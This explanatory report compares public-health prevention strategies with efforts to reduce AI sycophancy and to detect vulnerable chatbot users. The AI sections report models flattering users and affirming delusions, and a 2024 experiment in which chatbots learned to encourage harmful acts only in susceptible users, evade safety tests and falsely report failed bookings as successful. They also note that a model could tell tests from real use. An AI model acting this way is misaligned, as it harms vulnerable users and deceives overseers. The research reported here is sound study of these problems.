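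These conditions favour a population strategy but don't guarantee that it will work. Folic acid and the hepatitis B vaccine had already proved effective in the people who received them, so what remained was to reach everyone else. Manufacturers can also measure doses of both exactly. Less sycophantic models haven't been shown to be effective in this way, and there is no agreed unit for measuring sycophancy.

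## Where did high-risk strategies win in public health?

In the last years before smallpox was eradicated, health workers could easily tell whom to protect, as they could with hepatitis B in Alaska. The same is partly true of lung cancer screening among heavy smokers. In heart disease, two well-known analyses reached opposite conclusions, and a large Danish trial of screening and counselling had no effect.

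### Smallpox

The World Health Assembly resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but made little progress until it paid for a stronger programme in 1966. The programme mainly aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every country, so that the virus would run out of people to infect. *Smallpox Eradication* reports that each team in Guinea vaccinated an average of 2,000 people a day for two years.

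Mass vaccination against smallpox worked in northern countries, where health authorities checked the vaccine's quality and told people to be revaccinated every three years. *Smallpox* describes how it failed in the places where the disease was most common. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* gives the example of Central Java, which had 23 million people. A 1969 survey found that more than 95% had been vaccinated, yet there were over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the few who had been missed. Unvaccinated people were probably clustered together, so the virus could still pass from one to another.

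The World Health Organization's experts responded by telling countries to aim for 100% vaccination coverage. Vaccinators who needed high totals then repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren because they were easy to reach, while many other people remained unprotected.

Health workers searched for people with smallpox and vaccinated those around them, a method known as surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination. Bill Foege, working in eastern Nigeria, showed that this worked far better than vaccinating indiscriminately. D. A. Henderson, who led the global programme, then adopted and promoted it, according to the tribute *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*. Henderson also stopped judging the programme by the number of vaccinations and set a target of zero cases. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

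Containment did not simply replace mass vaccination. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* explains that the 1966 plan already included weekly case reports and the vaccination of patients' contacts and neighbours. Many places where containment later succeeded already had high vaccination rates, which would have slowed the virus. Nobody randomly assigned regions to one method or the other, so we can't tell how well containment would have worked alone.

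Smallpox was unusually well suited to targeting. Most patients had a distinctive rash that villagers could recognise, and they rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. The vaccine could still protect people who received it within a few days of exposure. Animals did not carry the virus, so each new case came from an earlier human one, and most new cases occurred among the people around known patients. The concentration in the break-even formula was therefore close to 100%, provided that the searchers found every outbreak.

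Health workers were also responding to an event rather than a personal trait. A villager's risk depended on whether someone nearby had smallpox, so it could be very high one month and negligible the next. The closest equivalent for an AI company is flagging a dangerous conversation. But a villager's rash gave health workers time to protect others who were still well, whereas the user who shows signs of delusion in a conversation is the person the company needs to protect.

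### Lung cancer screening

Most people who die of lung cancer have smoked, so doctors can narrow the search by asking people whether they have ever smoked. The National Lung Screening Trial in the United States enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years and who still smoked or had stopped within the previous 15 years. Researchers offered them three yearly screenings with either low-dose CT or an ordinary chest X-ray.

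After a median of 6.5 years, 356 people in the CT group had died of lung cancer, compared with 443 in the X-ray group. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* gives the reduction as 20%, with a plausible range of about 7 to 27%. Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower. About 320 people had to have the three scans to prevent one lung cancer death. The same article gives a higher number for breast cancer screening, 465 to 601 women.

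The trial achieved this with a test whose positive results were usually wrong. *Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection* reports a "96% false-positive rate". This must be the share of positive scans that turned out not to be cancer, because *Emerging Approaches to Complement Low-Dose Computerized Tomography for Lung Cancer Screening* puts the share of healthy people flagged at about 20 to 25% for a first scan. The positive predictive value was therefore only about 4%. Together, the two figures imply that if 1,000 heavy smokers have a first scan, doctors will flag some 200 to 250 of them wrongly and about 10 correctly.

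This low precision was tolerable because a positive scan led to further tests rather than straight to treatment. False alarms still caused anxiety and some unnecessary procedures, but people with tumours had a better chance of being treated in time. Doctors can reduce false alarms by ignoring smaller spots on the lung, at the risk of missing some early cancers. Doctors found 1,060 cancers in the CT group and 941 in the X-ray group. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, but others might never have made anyone ill.

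The trial shows that targeting saved lives, but not that it beat a population strategy, because the comparison was with X-rays rather than with a tobacco tax or a smoking ban. In the break-even formula, *h* was about 0.2, so screening would have prevented only about a fifth of lung cancer deaths even if everyone who was going to die of the disease had qualified and turned up. The later NELSON trial in the Netherlands and Belgium found a somewhat larger reduction, 26% after ten years.

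A measure that cut smoking enough could prevent far more deaths than screening, including many from heart disease. But it would do less for people who have already smoked for 30 years, because their risk stays raised long after they stop. Screening helps them in a way that prevention aimed at the next generation can't.

### Two answers on heart disease

Heart disease was Rose's own example, and later researchers have tested his argument with better data. *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies* (Emberson, Whincup and colleagues, 2004) favoured population-wide change, while *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) gave a much larger role to drug treatment for people at high overall risk. Both studies estimated what each strategy could achieve without trying either one out.

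| | Emberson and colleagues | Manuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Middle-aged British men without heart disease | Canadians aged 20 to 74, with or without heart disease |
| Outcome | Major cardiovascular disease | Deaths from coronary heart disease over ten years |
| Population measure | 10% lower cholesterol and 10% lower blood pressure | 2% lower cholesterol |
| Estimated benefit | 45% fewer cases | 5,160 fewer deaths |
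| High-risk measure | Four kinds of drug for the 6% of men at highest risk, or for the top 26% | Statins for the 12.9% of people at high overall risk |
| Estimated benefit | At most 11% fewer cases, or 34% with the wider group | 35,800 fewer deaths if everyone took the drug |

Much of the disagreement comes from how large an effect the studies assumed the population measure would have. Manuel and colleagues thought a 10% fall in cholesterol was optimistic, because community programmes had not achieved it. They chose 2%, the fall observed over ten years in a study of populations in 21 countries. If the benefit grew in proportion, a 10% fall would prevent about 25,800 deaths in their model. The drugs would prevent as many if roughly 70% of the people who qualified took them. Emberson and colleagues also assumed a 10% fall in blood pressure, which would favour the population measure further.

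Emberson and colleagues made a statistical correction that worked in the same direction. A person's blood pressure varies from day to day, so a single reading may not reflect its usual level. Relying on single readings makes the link between blood pressure and disease look weaker than it is, an error called regression dilution bias. Correcting it raises the estimated benefit of lowering everyone's usual blood pressure.

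The studies also counted different people. In Canada, those who already had heart disease accounted for 35% of predicted deaths. They are easy to identify and have a lot to gain from treatment, so including them makes the high-risk strategy look much better. Emberson and colleagues were studying how to prevent a first illness, so they left these people out. A company comparing strategies for its assistant would similarly have to decide whether to include users who are already in crisis.

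Manuel and colleagues found that over half of Canadian adults had less than a 0.1% risk of dying from heart disease within ten years, and that this group accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths. They concluded that risk was fairly concentrated. But part of this concentration comes from the age range, since a sample that starts at age 20 includes many people whose risk is low simply because they are young. Most of them will reach an age when heart disease is common, and a ten-year calculation leaves out the benefit of protecting them until then.

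Vinther, Jørgensen and Borglykke (2013), in *Need to combine individual strategies with population-level strategies*, found the opposite pattern among 6,784 Danes who were aged 30 to 60 at the start. Over ten years, more than 75% of heart disease events occurred among people whose predicted risk was between 0 and 5%, and fewer than 10% among those above 20%. Unlike the Canadian figures, these included non-fatal events. The concentration of cases therefore depends partly on which people and which harms researchers count.

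The clearest finding in favour of targeting is that doctors could prevent more deaths by selecting patients by overall risk than by cholesterol alone. In Rose's day, they typically gave drugs to people whose cholesterol was above a fixed level. Manuel and colleagues estimated that this would prevent 15,500 deaths. They estimated that selecting people by overall risk, which also takes account of age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, would prevent more than twice as many while treating only slightly more people. Two-thirds of the people selected by overall risk had cholesterol below the old cut-off.

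Despite these results, Manuel and colleagues chose not to say which strategy was more effective, and recommended both. Historical evidence gives some support to using both. Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies of the fall in heart disease deaths in rich countries since 1970. They attributed 48% of the fall to the population strategy and 42% to the clinical one, with wide variation between studies. But the clinical share reflects medical care in general, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from finding high-risk people before they fell ill. *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, a review of research published up to August 2023, found no randomised trial of that strategy for preventing first strokes and heart disease.

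### Screening and advice in Copenhagen

Researchers have run randomised trials of screening followed by advice. *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease* (Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the largest, Inter99, which took place in the suburbs of Copenhagen. The researchers invited 11,629 people aged 30 to 60 for a health check and compared them with 47,987 others who did not know a trial was under way.

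Staff estimated each participant's risk of heart disease and gave personal advice to anyone with an unhealthy lifestyle. They offered those at high risk six group sessions on smoking, diet and exercise, and invited them back after one and three years. Everyone who had come to the first check could return for a final session after five years.

Ten years later, heart disease was no less common among the people invited. Their rate was 1.03 times that of the comparison group (plausible range 0.94 to 1.13). Strokes and deaths did not differ significantly either. The result only partly fits Rose's experience. His high-risk civil servants gave up smoking when doctors singled them out. Many people in Inter99 also improved their habits, but their new habits did not reduce disease in the population.

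Low attendance was one likely reason. Only 52.4% of those invited came to the first check, and people who stay away from such programmes tend to be poorer and less healthy. A 6% reduction among everyone invited is still within the range of plausible results, and could mean a reduction of about a tenth among those who came. Jørgensen and colleagues doubted that higher attendance would have helped, because they saw no sign of a benefit.

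The programme also did little to single people out, since it classed 60% of participants as high-risk, too many for intensive help. At the start, 1,293 people, about 11% of those invited to the trial, attended the group sessions, the most demanding part of the programme. New habits may have been hard to keep up, as Rose had warned. Family doctors may also have been helping many of the high-risk patients already, leaving less for the programme to add.

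Jørgensen and colleagues contrast this with cancer screening, where doctors carry out the treatment and the patient doesn't have to change habits for life. That difference may matter more than the accuracy of the test. Most of the people flagged by the lung scans did not have cancer, but doctors had an effective treatment for those who did. Inter99 used a risk score developed for Danes, but could offer little beyond advice.

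High-risk strategies therefore need an accurate marker, an effective treatment and concentrated cases, and strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. The marker can raise many false alarms if they are easy to check, as in lung screening, but it has to pick up most of the people who would otherwise be harmed. An AI company would avoid one of the problems in Copenhagen, because it can check conversations without inviting anyone to an appointment. It could still face the other problem, because showing a flagged user a helpline number is closer to giving advice than to removing a tumour, since the user has to act on it.

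### When mass prevention does harm

Population measures can fail too. The standard example is clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that Rose cited. In a World Health Organization trial that began in the 1960s, men with raised cholesterol who took clofibrate had fewer non-fatal heart attacks but more deaths than similar men who took a placebo. Rose estimated the rate of fatal complications at only about one per thousand men per year.

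A risk of that size is almost impossible to notice in ordinary practice. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would see about one extra death in five years and would have no reason to blame the drug.

Whether such a risk is acceptable depends on who takes the drug. Suppose that a drug prevents a fifth of deaths from heart disease but causes one other death per thousand users each year. Among men with a 1% yearly risk of dying from heart disease, it would prevent two deaths per thousand each year and cause one, so it would be worth giving. Among men with a 0.2% risk, it would prevent only 0.4 deaths per thousand and still cause one, so it would do more harm than good.

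For an assistant with 1.2 billion users, if a change to the model caused one extra death a year per million users, 1,200 more people would die each year, and no test on a few thousand people would detect the risk.

A mass programme can also have different effects on different people. In the MYRIAD trial, 85 British schools with 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 either continued their usual social and emotional teaching or offered ten lessons in mindfulness, which trains people to pay calm attention to their thoughts and feelings. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) found that after a year the two groups were almost identical in risk of depression, behaviour and well-being. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect. The other schools also taught social and emotional skills, so the result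 shows that mindfulness added nothing to that teaching, but doesn't show whether the teaching itself works.

The average result did not apply to all pupils. In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) divided pupils into groups at low and high risk of mental health problems, based on their characteristics at the start of the trial. High-risk pupils who had the mindfulness lessons reported slightly more symptoms of depression and lower well-being than high-risk pupils who did not, both straight after the lessons and a year later. The gap in depression scores straight after the lessons was 1.4 points on a 60-point scale.

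Montero-Marin and colleagues called the differences too small to be clinically relevant, but warned that the lessons might be unsuitable for pupils who already had symptoms. The analysis was exploratory and tested many possible differences without adjusting for their number, so some findings could be due to chance. It is still a reason for caution, especially as Kuyken and colleagues had recorded no adverse events linked to the lessons, so researchers who looked only at averages and reported incidents would have seen no sign of a problem.

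*Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) followed up the pupils after about two years and again found little benefit. Some small negative effects from the first year had disappeared, but those effects were for pupils as a whole, so their disappearance does not show what happened to the high-risk group. The pandemic also disrupted the follow-up, and the researchers reached only 42% of the pupils in the larger of the trial's two cohorts.

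Jones and colleagues discuss two ways such lessons might harm vulnerable pupils. Paying attention to distressing feelings may make those feelings worse if nobody helps the pupil manage them, although the evidence for this is weak. Pupils with serious difficulties may also need a different kind of help than their classmates do. Most pupils hardly practised outside the lessons, which could explain the lack of benefit but not why some pupils did worse.

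A less sycophantic model could likewise help most users and harm a few, for example if people already in despair took disagreement as rejection.

### Universal and targeted lessons together

In theory, using both strategies should prevent more harm than using either alone. The Climate and Preventure (CAP) study tested this with alcohol prevention in Australian schools. Newton, Teesson and colleagues designed the trial because they knew of no proven programme aimed at both high-risk and low-risk pupils (*The CAP study, evaluation of integrated universal and selective prevention strategies*, 2012).

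The researchers assigned whole schools to one of four groups:

- Climate Schools, an internet-based course for every pupil
- Preventure, a programme only for pupils with personality traits that make heavy drinking more likely
- both programmes
- a control group

The trial included 2,190 pupils in 26 schools, most of them aged 13 or 14. According to the study team's summary in *Pathways to prevention*, both programmes worked. Pupils who took the universal course, with or without the targeted one, knew more about the harms of alcohol and cannabis than the control group. Their drinking increased more slowly, and fewer of them began binge drinking. Among high-risk pupils, those who received the targeted programme still had slower growth in drinking, binge drinking and alcohol-related harm three years later.

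Targeting did better in the Australian trial than in SEYLE, the European suicide prevention trial, where screening had no significant effect. One possible reason is that the Australian programme gave high-risk pupils help designed for their personality, while the European one mainly referred them to outside services. The trials also dealt with very different problems, and drinking is far more common among teenagers than suicide attempts.

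The results do not show which Australian programme was better, because the researchers judged the universal course by its effect on all pupils and the targeted one by its effect on high-risk pupils. A targeted programme could greatly reduce drinking among a minority of pupils but barely change the school's average.

Combining the two programmes brought no detectable advantage. Both tried to change the same behaviour, so pupils who responded to one may have had little left to gain from the other. The earlier estimates for using both strategies on an assistant may be too high for the same reason. But the trial averaged only six or seven schools per group and could easily have missed a modest additional benefit.

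## How far can changing the model for everyone reduce sycophancy?

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic for everyone, then reversed the change within days. Companies have since reduced sycophancy on purpose, with large improvements in their own tests and more mixed results in outside tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday staff responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before every chat. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

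About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. In less than a week, OpenAI changed how much sycophancy these users were exposed to, then reversed the change.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

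An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can together push a model towards flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If a first change makes approval count for 20% of the total, the frank reply still scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If a second change raises that weight to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training begins to favour flattery. The two replies score equally when approval counts for a third of the total.

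The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That was weak evidence, because the test measured thumbs-ups, preferences and usage, and users tend to approve of flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

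The company then promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose between several default personalities. With that choice, exposure to sycophancy would again depend partly on the individual user, since people who enjoy flattery might pick a more flattering personality.

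A sudden change like this allows the kind of before-and-after comparison that Parikh and colleagues proposed. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports one, and a few days of exposure might be too short for any effect to show up in health records. The episode shows that a developer's choices can quickly change how sycophantic an assistant is. But restoring the old version only removed the increase, and a company has to train the model differently to go below the old level.

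### Ways to train a less sycophantic model

A company can train its model with a score that flattery cannot easily raise. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys whose true answers nobody can check. It rewards an answer for being more common than the respondents predicted, so people gain nothing by just repeating what they expect everyone else to say.

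A company can also change the examples a model learns from. Google researchers trained models on simple artificial examples in which the correct answer contradicts the user's stated view. According to the summary *Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy*, this measurably reduced sycophancy without making the models less helpful overall.

A model trained against sycophancy may learn to disagree whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that this training can damage a model's ability to revise its answers for good reasons. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on a test that counts only abandoned correct answers, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users corrected them. Some tests therefore count separately how often pressure changes a right answer to a wrong one and how often it changes a wrong answer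 to a right one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have written rules for their models' behaviour, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. A company can train a model to follow such rules by having another model grade its replies against them.

Because much of the sycophancy in open models is present before preference training, Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start earlier, when they select training data. They identified a pattern of activity linked to sycophancy in each of three open models, and checked that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this pattern. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. A developer could filter or rewrite such data, although they caution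 that strongly activating the pattern doesn't prove that a dataset causes sycophancy.

Their results also show why a single overall target for sycophancy can mislead a developer. The table compares each model before and after all the training that follows the raw-text stage.

| Model | Gives up a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's stated opinion | Flatters or spares the user when giving advice |
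|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

All three models became better at defending facts and more sycophantic about opinions and personal matters. The comparison is rough because models trained only on raw text often reply incoherently, and the researchers had to discard those replies. Still, a company that tested the models only on factual questions would have reported an improvement in all three. The chat logs of delusional users and the experiments on quarrels suggest that much of the harm arises in conversations about opinions and personal matters.

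### Training on relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy in personal advice. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

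The overall rate of sycophancy was 9%, but it was 25% in chats about relationships and 38% in chats about spirituality. In some relationship chats, the assistant agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic chose to work on relationship advice because it produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, even though spirituality had the highest rate. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and a quarter of those were sycophantic. That is 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the sycophantic ones. The other two thirds came from topics where the average rate was only about 7%. As with Down's syndrome births, most cases arose outside the obvious group to target. Halving sycophancy in relationship advice alone would have reduced the overall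 rate only from 9% to 7.5%.

The researchers looked for reasons why Claude was more sycophantic when giving relationship advice. People pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback but only 9% of those without. More frequent pushback can explain only a little of the difference, because six more conversations with pushback in every hundred, each with a 9-point higher chance of sycophancy, would raise the rate by about half a percentage point. Hearing only one side of a story probably matters more, and the kind of pushback people use in a quarrel may too.

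Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships, using the patterns that had led Claude to be sycophantic, such as users criticising its first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. Anthropic used these conversations in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

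The researchers tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so prefilling makes it harder for them to change course. On this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. It also did better across the other areas, which accounted for most of the sycophantic conversations.

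In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

Anthropic does not claim that the relationship scenarios caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two versions. The halving was measured on deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't mean the rate in everyday relationship chats fell from 25% to 12.5%. If the test included some conversations in which Opus 4.6 had failed, that model would look worse than it usually is, and even an identical successor would seem to have improved.

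A further weakness is that Claude models wrote the replies, graded them in training and judged the results. If Claude models miss some kinds of sycophancy, such as subtle validation, the training could leave them in place and the test would not detect them. Staff checked a small share of the grades by hand.

The transcripts also cover only the conversations themselves, so the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. About 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive advice, which would be a first step towards measuring what happens to users as well as the advice they get.

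### Audits with simulated users

Anthropic had reported larger reductions in December 2025, using an automated audit. One Claude model plays a user in a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. On Petri, a public version of the audit, they also scored lower for sycophancy than any other company's leading model in November 2025. The scores are relative, so they don't show how often any of these models was sycophantic.

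The same models did much worse when Anthropic gave them older conversations to continue, in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected its course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some conversations may have needed little correction, because Anthropic had not selected ones that had gone wrong. Even so, it took the results as a sign that all three models could improve a lot. Anthropic attributes the difference between Haiku and Opus to a trade-off between frankness and warmth, since it had trained Haiku to push back more and Opus less.

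Prefilling alone does not prevent a model from recovering. In a similar test with conversations about mental health struggles and suicide, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Recovery may be easier in these conversations because a person in crisis gives the model a clearer reason to change its tone than someone who is enjoying agreement does.

Sycophancy may be especially hard to correct in delusional conversations. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 5.5 with simulated users who voiced delusional ideas. When Luthra told a model to be honest, or that its replies had made the user more confident, it pushed back, but within a few turns it was affirming the ideas again. The models could criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so they did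 not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a brief correction cannot outweigh all the earlier validation, but has not tested this. The experiments were small, and most involved a single model.

These results suggest that a less sycophantic model will help people who start a new conversation more than people already deep in an old one. The second group probably includes many of the users at greatest risk, and the effect on them matters most if severe harm is concentrated among a few users.

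None of these tests measures harm to people. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, trusting users always recover in the end if fewer than one in six replies are sycophantic. A chatbot that began with 60% sycophantic replies would need about 72% fewer to get below that threshold, so halving them would not be enough. The 70 to 85% reductions in Anthropic's audit would be roughly enough if audit scores translated directly into the frequency of sycophantic replies and if real users were like simulated ones. Neither is likely to be exactly true, but the example shows that the difference between a 50% and an 80% reduction may matter more than it seems to.

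### Models of late 2026

Anthropic's newer models have mostly continued to improve. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, although the new model gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Progress is not guaranteed with every release, however. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, a measure that covers many problems besides sycophancy.

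Each release can change a very large group's exposure to sycophancy all at once. In August 2026, OpenAI gave everyone on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans a new default model for everyday chats, while Plus and Pro subscribers got a different one (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). A company that does this has to test both models, since results for the paid model are weak evidence about the exposure of people who use the free one.

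Outside tests show that some models now hardly ever accept plain falsehoods. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which researchers kept repeating one false statement to each of seven models. The most resistant model accepted the statement in 0.08% of its replies and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, which a test that asked each question only once could have missed.

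The results are worse for less clear-cut facts. UNESCO and University College London asked 15 models climate questions, then objected to their correct answers. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection, according to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026). Their report gives no results for individual models, so Illingworth tried a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. This sample is too small to rank the three products, but it shows that the kind of pressure matters.

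Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask don't tell* that the way users phrase their input also affects how sycophantic a model is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the risk is greatest when people seek advice while vulnerable or when the stakes are high. A company that tests its model with neutral questions may therefore measure a low rate of sycophancy, even if its distressed users tend to write in a way that draws more agreement.

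These differences help explain why Anthropic's audits show large improvements since Opus 4.1, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024 in how far assistants slant their arguments towards the user. The audits test for serious failures over a long conversation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann measured a milder slant in first replies about everyday decisions. Companies may have reduced the serious failures without changing the milder slant. That would be a reasonable priority if serious harm comes mainly from extreme replies, but it would do less to reduce the small effects on ordinary users, which a population strategy is also supposed to address.

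The clearest sign that developers can influence the extreme cases is that their products respond to them differently. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis talking to several chatbots. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down. The simulated user was the same each time, so the differences came from the chatbots. Rose recommended this kind of comparison between populations for finding causes that everyone in one population shares. Luke Nicholls, one of the researchers, called the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure" in a statement quoted by Futurism.

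All of these tests rely on a model treating simulated users as it would real ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, and that it mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models. So far, this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If a future model behaved noticeably better when it suspected a test, its scores would overstate how much sycophancy had fallen for real users.

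### What an average can hide

A change to the model can lower the average rate of sycophancy and still make some users worse off. Suppose that a model is sycophantic in 9% of each user's conversations. A new version lowers the rate to 4% for 99% of users but raises it to 60% for the rest. The average falls to about 4.6%, so the company could truthfully report that it had roughly halved sycophancy, even though the rate is nearly seven times higher for one user in a hundred.

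An experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows how training could produce such a pattern. The researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model was used in the next round.

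In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence. The chatbot behaved almost entirely safely at first, but every user rewarded it for encouraging them, and within a few cycles it learned to do so. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sensible advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give sensible advice to the rest.

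A model earns the most reward by encouraging only the susceptible 2% of users. Training would soon stop it from encouraging everyone, because that would displease the other 98%, but if it encouraged nobody it would miss the approval of the 2%. This holds however small the susceptible group is, as long as the model can tell who belongs to it. The model did this using cues in the users' background information. Williams and colleagues had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even when they left such descriptions out.

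Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Scores often did not change even when every user was susceptible, so the rarity of the targeted users only partly explains this. The tests also used different kinds of conversation from those in which the model had learned to do harm.

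Two remedies worked less well than the researchers expected. They first mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, making it look safer than it was. They then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, it stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of travelling instead.

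The experiment involved no real people, and its models were far weaker than those of late 2026. Its relevance to real products depends on whether some people reward replies that harm them. Some apparently do, since Sharma and colleagues found that users who seemed to have acted on a false belief gave more thumbs-ups than average. Assistants that remember earlier chats also have more of the cues a model would need to recognise such users.

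The GPT-4o update came about six months after the experiment and relied partly on the same kind of feedback, but it made the model flatter users in general. OpenAI knew within two days that something was wrong. If the model had flattered only the most susceptible 2%, most users would have had nothing to report, and the people affected might have been pleased with it.

Since then, researchers have begun to test for this kind of harm by simulating vulnerable users. Anthropic does this when it measures the encouragement of delusions, and the New York and London researchers did it with their invented patient. Simulation is better at finding rare failures than sampling ordinary conversations. If a model behaves badly with one user in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand users has a 37% chance of including none of them. But a simulated user reveals a failure only if it gives the cues that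 trigger the failure, and researchers have to guess those cues.

Williams and colleagues recommend that companies carefully inspect replies from the conversations they trained the model on, which outsiders usually can't do. They found that another model could recognise blatantly harmful replies in such conversations but often missed subtle manipulation. To find out whether a new model has helped the users at greatest risk, a company would also have to identify those users and measure the model's results for them separately.

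## How accurately can vulnerable users be detected?

Vulnerable users are hard to identify mainly because few users are in serious trouble at any one time, so even a test that classifies almost everyone correctly can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### The base-rate problem

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of them, or 630 people. The number of other users it flags by mistake depends on its specificity.

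| Specificity | True cases flagged | Other users flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 630 | 49,965 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 5.9% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |

At 95% specificity, the company would have to flag about 80 people to find each true case. Specificity would have to be about 99.94% for half of the flagged people to be true cases.

OpenAI compares detecting vulnerable users to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones".

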